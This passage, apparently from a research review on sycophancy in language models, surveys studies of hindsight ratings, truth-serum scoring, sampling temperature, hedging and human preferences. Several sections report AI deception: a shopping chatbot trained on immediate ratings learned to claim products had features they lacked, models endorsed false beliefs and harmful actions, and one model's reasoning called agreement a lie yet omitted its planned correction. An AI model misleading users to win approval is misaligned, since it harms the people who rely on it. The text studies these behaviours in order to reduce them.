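Gentzkow and Shapiro's model suggests delaying the rating until the rater has learned the truth. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with a shopping chatbot. The customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. The chatbot sees the full specifications of three products, and the customer can learn about them only by asking it. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, buying a product without the feature is worth −1, and buying one with the feature is worth up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable product.

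The researchers trained some models on immediate ratings, given at the end of the conversation, and others on hindsight ratings, given after the customer had made a decision and seen a simulated outcome, such as the new television lacking the feature. A large language model played both customer and judge during training. With the small model Llama 2, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average value to customers fell to −0.71. The model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a value of 0.18.

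Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two versions of a newer model, Llama 3. The participants rated the chatbot after the conversation and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
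| Value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The more truthful chatbot scored only 0.05 points lower on immediate approval, a much smaller loss than with simulated customers, and more than a point higher on approval in hindsight. Whether approval conflicted with truth in this experiment therefore depended on when the researchers asked for the rating. The people in the study also rated the deceptive chatbot much lower than the simulated judge did, so results from simulated raters may exaggerate how much approval a chatbot loses by being truthful.

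Simulated outcomes work because the chatbot cannot influence them. The program that generates them isn't given the conversation, so a false claim about a television cannot make the simulated television better. Liang and colleagues found that the method still helped when the chatbot's own underlying model, which was less accurate, simulated the outcomes. Satisfaction was then 0.49 and the value to customers was 0.12. But a model could learn to repeat any predictable mistakes the simulator made, as with any other evaluator.

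The benefits extended slightly beyond shopping. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's preferences, the original Llama 3 scored 0.685, where lower is better. Training on immediate ratings raised this to 0.700, and training on hindsight ratings lowered it to 0.667. These are small changes in small, old models. The method also needs a consequence that reveals the truth, such as a buyer finding that a product lacks a feature, and a false belief about the brain may never have one.

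### Scoring answers without a judge

If nobody can check an answer, developers can change how they score it. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec devised for surveys in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Answers score higher when they are more common than people predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold the true opinion will make different predictions from those who don't. Like the scheme for the analyst, this method separates what people believe from what they expect others to say.

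Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, apply this to a single language model. They put a true-or-false question to the model 64 times, together with a user's opinion, and treat the 64 replies as the people in the survey. Each reply contains an answer and a predicted percentage. The main part of its score is

$$\log \frac{\text{share of replies that give this answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

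where the average is a geometric mean. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose a user endorses the ten-percent myth, 60% of the replies call it true, and every reply predicts that 75% will. "True" then scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, while "false" scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The minority answer wins because it is more common than expected, so this isn't the same as taking a majority vote. Training needs neither correct answers nor human ratings.

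Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group, a reply that repeats the user's opinion has a lower expected score than one that reports the model's own belief. The proof treats each reply as a rational agent with private evidence and assumes that the predictions already account for how often the group is sycophantic. It does not show that training will make the model less sycophantic. A group in which every reply stated the opposite of its belief would score as well as an honest group, but the researchers expect training to avoid this because models start out closer to honesty.

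They tested the method on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, with 100 questions it had not seen in training. The user's opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user gave an opinion and fell by 2 percentage points when the user did not, a drop within the range of chance. Training the same model on synthetic examples with known answers reduced the rate of changed answers to 1% and used about one eightieth of the computing power. The truth serum is therefore useful mainly when correct answers are unavailable.

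The results for other models were much weaker. On the same test, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 changed their answers slightly more often after training, though none of the increases was statistically significant. The rate for Phi-3 fell by 9 points, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to choose which saved version to test. They trained each model only once in each setting, so luck may explain some of the differences.

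It is also unclear why the method worked on SmolLM3. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions still reduced the changes by 14 points, even though it gives the model no direct reason to change its answers. A simpler score that uses no predictions and gives a larger reward for agreement on rare answers worked about as well as the full method. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers is what matters.

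Even when the truth serum works, it makes a model faithful to its own beliefs rather than to the facts, so it would preserve any error the model had learned. The experiment also didn't measure how much people liked the replies, so it cannot show whether this honesty lowers approval.

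## Whether random sampling escapes the limits

A language model draws its replies at random, so it could give the reply people like some of the time and the true one the rest of the time. Image restoration programs can also draw at random from the possible original images. Whether random sampling helps depends on the definition of approval.

### Matching the right proportions

Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions, and its evidence makes "yes" 70% likely for each one. If it always says "yes", it is wrong 30% of the time, the lowest error rate possible. But only 70% of the true answers are "yes", so a judge who knows this can tell the model's answers from true ones 65% of the time.

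With posterior sampling, the model says "yes" to a random 70% of the questions. Its answers have the right proportions, and the judge can only guess. But it wrongly says "no" 21% of the time and wrongly says "yes" another 21%, so its error rate rises to 42%.

Changing the sampling probabilities doesn't avoid this. If the model outputs "yes" with probability q, its error rate is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when q is 1, but its proportions are right only when q is 0.7. The image theorem also covers random sampling, because Blau and Michaeli's function P(D) is a minimum over every possible distribution of outputs given the observation. Sampling can therefore change where a program falls on the frontier, but it can't take the program past it.

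Chatbot developers control randomness mainly through the temperature T, which changes the probability P(i) of each possible next token i to

$$P_T(i) = \frac{P(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j P(j)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model uses its own probabilities. As T approaches zero, it always picks the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. If the model's probability of "yes" is an accurate 70%, temperature has these effects:

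| Temperature | Says "yes" | Error rate | Distance from the true share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 30 points |
| 0.5 | 84% | 36% | 14 points |
| 1 | 70% | 42% | 0 points |
| 2 | 60% | 46% | 10 points |

Temperatures from 0 to 1 cover the whole frontier. A temperature of 2 is worse than 1 on both counts.

Developers also truncate the distribution before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that sampling from the full distribution can spoil a text because the model occasionally picks a very improbable token. In the example, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 60% always produces "yes", while a threshold of 90% leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

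A model can sometimes match the true proportions with fewer errors than posterior sampling makes. Suppose "yes" is 90% likely to be correct for half the questions and 60% likely for the rest. Always saying "yes" is wrong 25% of the time, and posterior sampling is wrong 33% of the time. A model could instead say "yes" to all the 90% questions and to half of the others. Like posterior sampling, this would match the true 75% share of "yes" answers, but it would be wrong only 30% of the time. As before, only posterior sampling would satisfy a judge who also knew the evidence.

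The bounds on invented facts apply to calibrated models. Greedy decoding generally makes a model's output uncalibrated, but the output can still be false. If a model assigns equal probability to all 365 birthdays, choosing one by a fixed rule is wrong as often as drawing one at random.

### Fixed rules that imitate chance

A fixed rule can sometimes get the proportions right without randomness. In the 70% example, a model could answer "no" whenever the number of letters in the question ends in 0, 1 or 2, and "yes" otherwise. It would answer "yes" to roughly 70% of the questions and be wrong about 42% of the time, the same as with posterior sampling. But adding one word to a question could reverse the answer, and everyone who asked the same question would get the same reply.

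*Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2023) finds the same weakness in image restoration. It considers damage that involves no chance, such as masking part of a photograph, so the observation Y equals D(X) for an original image X and some function D. A restoration X̂ is consistent if damaging it in the same way gives back the observation, D(X̂) = Y. For a masked photograph, this means leaving the visible part unchanged.

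They prove that a program is both consistent and perfectly realistic if and only if it uses posterior sampling. The proof applies Bayes' rule to the program's outputs:

$$p_{\hat X|Y}(x|y) = \frac{p_{Y|\hat X}(y|x)\; p_{\hat X}(x)}{p_Y(y)}$$

Consistency makes the first factor in the numerator the same as for real originals, and perfect realism does the same for the second. The right-hand side is then the probability of original x given observation y. If several originals could have produced y, a program that always gives the same output for y cannot match this distribution.

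A program that uses no randomness can still produce nearly realistic outputs, but only by reacting strongly to tiny changes in its input. Ohayon and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly over a disc. The program is given a point's horizontal position and must supply the vertical one. A smooth rule places its outputs along a gentle curve, which looks nothing like the original scatter. A rule that zigzags rapidly between the top and bottom edges passes near almost every point. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from the zigzag rule, standard measures of realism could hardly distinguish them from real points, even though the outputs all lie on a curve that doesn't fill the disc.

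The same thing happened with face photographs missing their top three quarters. The researchers trained fixed and random programs to fill in the missing part, with and without a penalty for reacting to barely visible changes in the input. They measured realism with FID, an automatic score for the distance between two collections of images, where lower is better.

| Program | FID without the penalty | FID with the penalty |
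|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 14.4 | 39.1 |
| Random | 14.1 | 19.3 |

Stability reduced the fixed program's realism much more than the random program's. Without the penalty, the random program barely used its randomness and produced nearly the same face each time. Giving a program a source of randomness therefore does not ensure that it will learn to use it.

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, proved that this instability is unavoidable and extended the result to damage that includes random noise. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant K, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between pairs of restoration and observation and pairs of original and observation. For fixed programs with W below any chosen limit,

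$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

where m₁ and m₂ are positive constants that depend on the task and the limit. As W approaches zero, K must grow without bound.

The earlier Gaussian example doesn't contradict this. The fixed rule Y/√2 is perfectly realistic, very stable and more accurate than posterior sampling, but its pairs of output and observation don't have the same distribution as real pairs of original and observation. If Y/√2 were the original, the noise would be the remaining 0.29Y, which has a variance of 0.17 instead of 1. A judge who sees only outputs can't detect this mismatch.

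Freirich and colleagues show that, with squared error, some fixed rule is optimal for such a judge if the posterior mean varies continuously enough to have a probability density, as it does in the Gaussian case. In the 70% example, the posterior mean is always 0.7, so the evidence provides no basis for answering "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. The model has to choose using irrelevant details, such as the number of letters, or at random.

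### Random replies and average ratings

If approval is an average rating, randomness helps little, because mixing two replies only gives scores on the straight line between theirs. It can still help a developer meet an exact target. In the teacher's case, if policies must have a truth score of at least 0.9, the best mixture agrees with the teacher 10% of the time and corrects them otherwise. Its approval is 0.71, compared with 0.70 for always correcting, but it misleads one teacher in ten.

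Random policies can even create conflicts, since some pairs of objectives are hackable only when policies can be mixed. Best-of-N raises the average reward only because it selects among the random draws.

Randomness can help when approval means winning comparisons against whichever reply an opponent chooses. In the preference cycle from Shapira and colleagues' counterexample, agreement beats correction A 98% of the time, A beats correction B 94% of the time, and B beats agreement 64% of the time. Every fixed reply usually loses to one of the alternatives. Agreement is the safest, winning 36% of the time against its strongest alternative. A policy that agrees 42% of the time, gives B 45% of the time and A 13% wins half its comparisons against any of the three.

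Random sampling also helps a truthful model. The better of the two corrections, B, wins only 6% of the time against its strongest rival, but a random mixture of 55% A and 45% B wins at least 30% of the time against any rival. This narrows the gap between the best policy and the best truthful policy from 30 percentage points to 20. Sampling helps here only because the preferences form a cycle.

### Reward against probability

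Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, prove a different kind of exchange, which does involve sampling. It is between a reply's reward and its probability under the base model. For a policy at the exact optimum of RLHF, every reply to a given prompt satisfies

$$\log \pi_\beta(y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) + \beta\, r(y) - \log Z$$

This is the logarithm of the earlier formula for the trained policy. Now draw N replies from that policy and average both sides. By the law of large numbers, the average on the left settles near −H, where H is the policy's entropy. Therefore

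$$\text{average of } \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) \;+\; \beta \times \text{average reward} \;\approx\; \log Z - H$$

The right-hand side is constant, so if either the average reward or the average log probability is higher, the other must be lower. When the average reward is one point higher, the average log probability is β lower. At β = 1, that makes replies typically 2.7 times less probable under the base model.

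The proof uses typical sets. A collection of N replies is typical if its average log probability under the trained policy is within a margin ε of −H. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random collection is atypical is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of the log probability of a single reply. If V is 100 and ε is 0.5, a random collection of 10,000 replies has at most a 4% chance of being atypical. Tan and colleagues prove that this chance shrinks exponentially as N grows for transformers, the networks underlying most language models.

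The result is less informative than it first appears because the average reward and the average log probability of a large collection each settle near a fixed value. Two large collections from the same policy will therefore have almost the same averages, which leaves very little of one to exchange for the other. To move along the line, a developer has to change how the model samples, for example by raising the temperature. But that also changes the average on the left of the equation, so the theorem no longer guarantees the same constant. Tan and colleagues show that in some special cases, changing how the trained model samples is equivalent to changing the base model. For ordinary temperature and truncation settings, the evidence is experimental.

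One experiment generated text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF, using 25 combinations of truncation method and temperature, then repeatedly resampled the texts from each combination to make large collections. Across these collections, average reward and average log probability had a correlation of −0.93. Higher temperatures gave less probable text with a higher reward. At a temperature of 1, truncation gave more probable text with a lower reward than plain sampling.

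The analysis covered 50,000 collections, but they came from only 25 settings, so the correlation is less precise than it would be if the collections were independent. The pattern also cannot continue indefinitely, because at a high enough temperature all tokens become almost equally likely and the text turns into nonsense.

Among single replies, however, higher reward went with higher log probability (rank correlation 0.38). This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend among individuals reverses in group averages. A helpful reply may be more probable and better rewarded than a poor one, even though the settings that raise the average reward lower the average probability.

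None of this establishes a tradeoff between approval and truth, because probability under the base model does not measure truth. In the teacher's example, the base model gives agreement and blunt correction the same probability, 30%, although the agreement is false and the correction is true. Popular myths can be very probable, and a true reply can be improbable because it is long or unusually worded. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes a similar point about perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a model finds a text.

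Sampling can also make a model less accurate when only one output is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* considers a model that copies a string of bits, where a higher temperature makes random errors more likely. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of an error, a 500-step copy has a 39% chance of containing at least one.

### What experiments with sampling have found

Temperature should affect sycophancy mainly by strengthening or weakening a tendency the model already has. For example, the RLHF policy at β = 3 agrees with the teacher 76% of the time. Under the simplifying assumptions that temperature acts on whole replies and that each type of reply has only one wording, halving the temperature raises agreement to 92%, and doubling it lowers agreement to 61%. If the model mostly corrected the teacher, the effects would be reversed.

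In practice, the effect of temperature seems to be small. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who holds a false belief and argues for it over as many as 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the false belief as a general truth. They repeated the test with DeepSeek V4 Pro at four temperatures, using the same 100 questions:

| Temperature | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns | Average turn of collapse |
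|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 91% | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 93% | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 92% | 7.8 |
| 1 | 47% | 91% | 8.8 |

The average counts a conversation without a collapse as lasting 25 turns. With 100 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more. At their standard settings, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 65% of the questions within 25 turns and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 97%. All these figures include a few questions (8% for DeepSeek) on which the model's first reply failed to state the correct position.

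Tang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models write before replying. This reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and type of question. In one conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note. A model that sampled its answers according to the evidence would rarely endorse a claim it had identified as false, so these models were not sampling that way.

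Other experiments found similar stability. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) compares methods for reducing sycophancy on five models, with greedy decoding and then with random sampling. Average scores changed by at most four points, and the same method came first on every model. *Beacon* (2025), which tests whether models prefer a sound argument to a pleasing one, found three older models largely stable at temperatures from 0.5 to 1. At high temperatures, some stopped following the instructions for how to answer.

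Randomness has a clearer effect on faithfulness to a source text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether five models preserved the degree of certainty when paraphrasing or rewriting sentences from scientific articles and radiology reports. With ordinary sampling, the models changed the certainty in 30% to 49% of cases on average, and most models increased it more often than they reduced it. Greedy decoding raised these rates by 9% to 20%, mainly by increasing certainty more often.

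One possible explanation is that caution can be worded in many ways, such as "may", "might" and "could", which split its probability. A confident wording can then be the most probable single choice even if caution is more likely overall. In that case, greedy decoding would always drop the caution, while sampling would often keep it. Belem and colleagues did not test this explanation. They used a language model to compare certainty, and its judgements agreed with the human consensus better than a typical individual's did.

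Like sampling, instructions were only a partial remedy. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported lowered the rate of changes in scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%. It also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which corrects the average bias but leaves many individual sentences unfaithful.

In conversations based on a source text, randomness reduces faithfulness. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) found that greedy decoding tends to copy the source, while random sampling produces livelier replies with more unsupported claims. In 2022, Lee and colleagues introduced a compromise called factual-nucleus sampling, which reduces randomness as a sentence goes on because errors are more common towards the end.

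CoDe, the method Yang and colleagues propose, uses no randomness. At each step, it calculates the model's token scores with and without the source text and takes a weighted average. The scores that use the source get more weight when the two sets disagree or when the model is unsure without the source. CoDe then adjusts the result in favour of tokens closely related to the source and picks the highest-scoring token. The table shows results for Llama 2 on one set of conversations. The creativity score is higher when a reply draws on the source without copying long passages.

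| Method | Random | Diversity | Creativity | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | No | 31.4 | 30.0 | 86.9% |
| Nucleus | Yes | 35.6 | 34.3 | 79.7% |
| Factual-nucleus | Yes | 34.1 | 32.9 | 82.0% |
| CoDe | No | 35.6 | 29.9 | 90.8% |

CoDe matched nucleus sampling on diversity and was more faithful than greedy decoding, so neither older method had achieved the best possible combination of the two. But CoDe scored below both random methods on creativity. When Yang and colleagues removed the adjustment towards the source, creativity rose to 33.9 and faithfulness fell to 85.5%, so there was still a tradeoff between creativity and faithfulness.

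Five people also compared replies to 200 prompts. They preferred CoDe's replies for naturalness 1.5 times as often as those from greedy decoding and 1.9 times as often as those from nucleus sampling, and also judged them more faithful. In this case, better decoding improved both faithfulness and one kind of approval through better word choice rather than randomness.

### Stating the probability

In the 70% example, the model has another option, which is to say that the answer is "probably yes, about 70% likely". This is a new kind of output, so the earlier limit of 30% on the error rate of yes-or-no answers doesn't apply to it. To compare all three options, we can treat "yes" as a stated probability of 1 and "no" as 0, and measure the squared error as in the example of the historian:

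| Reply | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| "About 70% likely" | 0.21 |
| Always "yes" | 0.30 |
| "Yes" 70% of the time, otherwise "no" | 0.42 |

Stating the probability also shows every user how uncertain the answer is. A user who receives a sampled "no" cannot know that the model gave "yes" a higher probability.

If the people the model imitates sometimes state their uncertainty, as in the historian's case, "about 70% likely" can also pass as real, unlike a blurred photograph.

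How much random sampling lowers average ratings depends on the raters. Suppose they later learn the answer and give 1 to a correct "yes" or "no" and 0 to a wrong one. Always saying "yes" then averages 0.70, while posterior sampling averages 0.58. Stating the probability doesn't reduce approval if people rate it at 0.70 or more. Raters who never learn the answer might rate a confident "yes" much higher, so honesty about uncertainty would lose more approval.

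Reward models penalise uncertainty. Fein and colleagues argue that an unbiased reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All the models they tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. A correction to the reward models substantially reduced this bias, so it isn't inherent to learned rewards.

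Part of the bias may come from human comparisons. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the data used to train earlier reward models and found that raters disliked expressions of doubt. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in the replies raters rejected. Raters seemed to prefer plain statements, which the reward model tested also scored highest.

Experiments with users show that hedging can lower approval, but its effects vary. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a word game in which people were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that had added hedges or emphasis. It also describes a 2024 experiment with answers to search questions. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them, but people also relied less on wrong answers, and their own answers became more accurate.

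Refusing to answer is a more extreme way to express uncertainty than stating a probability. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, and not simply because they mistook the inventions for facts. Explaining a refusal reduced the loss of satisfaction but did not eliminate it. A stated probability gives the user more information than a refusal does, so it probably lowers satisfaction less than these results suggest.

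How much approval a model loses by hedging also depends on whether it hedges in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task people did with an AI partner. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns fell only from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance.

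The researchers could do this because they knew which turns were wrong. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct turns. Acceptance dropped about as much on correct turns as on the errors the AI had flagged, and neither drop was statistically significant. Hedging is therefore most useful when a model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated users' preferences while holding the judged accuracy of replies fixed, and found that the taste for hedging varied so much that many users had the opposite preference from the average user. A single reward model for everyone would hide this difference. A model that suited its wording to each user could state its uncertainty and lose less approval.

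Like abstaining, stating a probability doesn't avoid the problem posed by the ten-percent myth, because an honest statement would be that the claim is almost certainly false. This also corrects the teacher, so its approval depends on how people rate corrections.

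## Which answers people reward

Training increases false agreement only if the reward favours it, and the reward largely reflects what people prefer. Researchers have looked for a preference for false agreement in the comparisons developers use for training, in experiments, and in ratings from real conversations.

### What raters choose in comparisons

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice when the others stayed the same. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen comparisons, making it about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

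No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, but truthfulness also helped. Training can amplify even a small advantage. If replies that agreed with the user won 56% of comparisons and nothing else affected the reward, RLHF would raise the rate of agreement from 20% to 24% at β = 1 and to about 45% at β = 5.

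Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one they prepared a bare denial, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. They chose the persuasive reply by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model for Claude 2 scored agreement above the bare denial 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

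Human judges saw only the explained correction and the answer that agreed with the user. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were not the users who held the beliefs, so the experiment measures how often a persuasive falsehood convinces a third party, not how much people dislike being corrected.

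In 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization* analyzed hh-rlhf again, along with two newer datasets: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' replies, and Community Alignment, where people from five countries choose among four. An AI grader rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and judged whether the user's claim was valid.

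| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (more − less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Some of this preference is harmless, because agreement is the right response to a valid claim. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 3.4 points in hh-rlhf, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So raters in general don't seem to prefer inappropriate agreement, but Chatbot Arena's voters did on moral or interpersonal questions.

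Voters on Chatbot Arena judge replies to their own prompts, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to prompts they wrote. This support is weak because the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions to raters.

The same researchers found that information about the user can increase sycophancy without any new ratings. They gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, and a long technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The experiment did not test whether users liked the personalised replies more.

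For personal advice, raters seem to reward tact more than agreement with bad premises. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied their ELEPHANT test to preference comparisons on 1,404 requests for advice. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as suggestions instead of commands. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to recommend coping with a situation instead of changing it.

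These requests have no correct answer, and a correct reply can validate the user as easily as a wrong one. *FIGS* (2026) tested ELEPHANT's validation measure on 50 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply reached the conclusion the evidence supported, and the other agreed with the user without checking. The measure flagged both replies in 48 pairs. A preference for validation is therefore not evidence that people prefer false agreement.

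### Affirmation in personal advice

The most detailed experiments on affirmation concern conflicts between people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models with human advisers and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often.

On 3,027 requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster in 51% of these cases, against 0% for humans. Both differences appear to be in percentage points, since no rate can be 51% higher than zero. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing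 harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

These rates count only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the action. A typical model did so for 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, and took neither side in the rest.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much affirmation changed each average, compared with disapproval,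 on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
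| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The last four rows show approval, which affirmation raised in every experiment. In relative terms, quality ratings rose by 9% to 15% and willingness to return by about 13%. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest. The first two rows concern moral judgement and intentions. After affirmation, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 75% after disapproval.

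None of these outcomes concerns a factual claim. For the imagined conflicts, a Reddit community's verdict is the standard of correctness. For the real ones, nobody had established who was at fault, so the disapproving chatbot was not necessarily more accurate. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants often took attempts at neutrality as affirmation. The differences therefore combine the approval gained by affirming participants with the approval lost by disapproving of them.

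### When flattery lowers trust

Agreement and flattery can have opposite effects. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), presented at the CHI conference in 2026, separated the two in an experiment with 224 people. Participants discussed autonomous vehicles with a chatbot (University of Florida, *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*). The chatbot either kept its position or moved towards the participant's, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral.

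In one study, when a chatbot paid people compliments and changed its position to agree with them, it seemed less authentic and they trusted it less. When its tone was neutral, changing position made it seem more authentic and increased trust. Apparently, obvious flattery made people suspicious of the agreement, and without compliments they took it as sincere. The topic was a matter of opinion, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to agreement with a factual error.

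Cheng, Lee and colleagues similarly found that affirmation increased trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was also warm and human-like. But style had no detectable effect on ratings of quality or on how strongly affirmation changed participants' judgements.

False agreement on factual matters can reduce trust. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 people, some of whom used a chatbot that endorsed false answers. They trusted it enough to use it only 58% of the time, and their reported trust fell during the task, while the comparison group's rose. The opposite happened with personal conflicts, possibly because errors of fact are easier to notice than one-sided advice.

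People also differ in what they want. In one of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A single rating combines both judgments, so a reward model trained on such ratings may learn to imitate understanding even when the advice is no better.

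### Ratings of deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that most of the company's standard tests looked good before the release. A small number of users also tried the new version before then and seemed to like it. They could give replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and compare them side by side.

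The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for in its release process. The company released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. It began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday. According to its early assessment, several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy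 in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The episode is strong evidence that users' immediate ratings can favour a more sycophantic model. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published neither the ratings nor a test of each change. It also provides little evidence about factual accuracy, because the behaviour OpenAI describes consisted largely of validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

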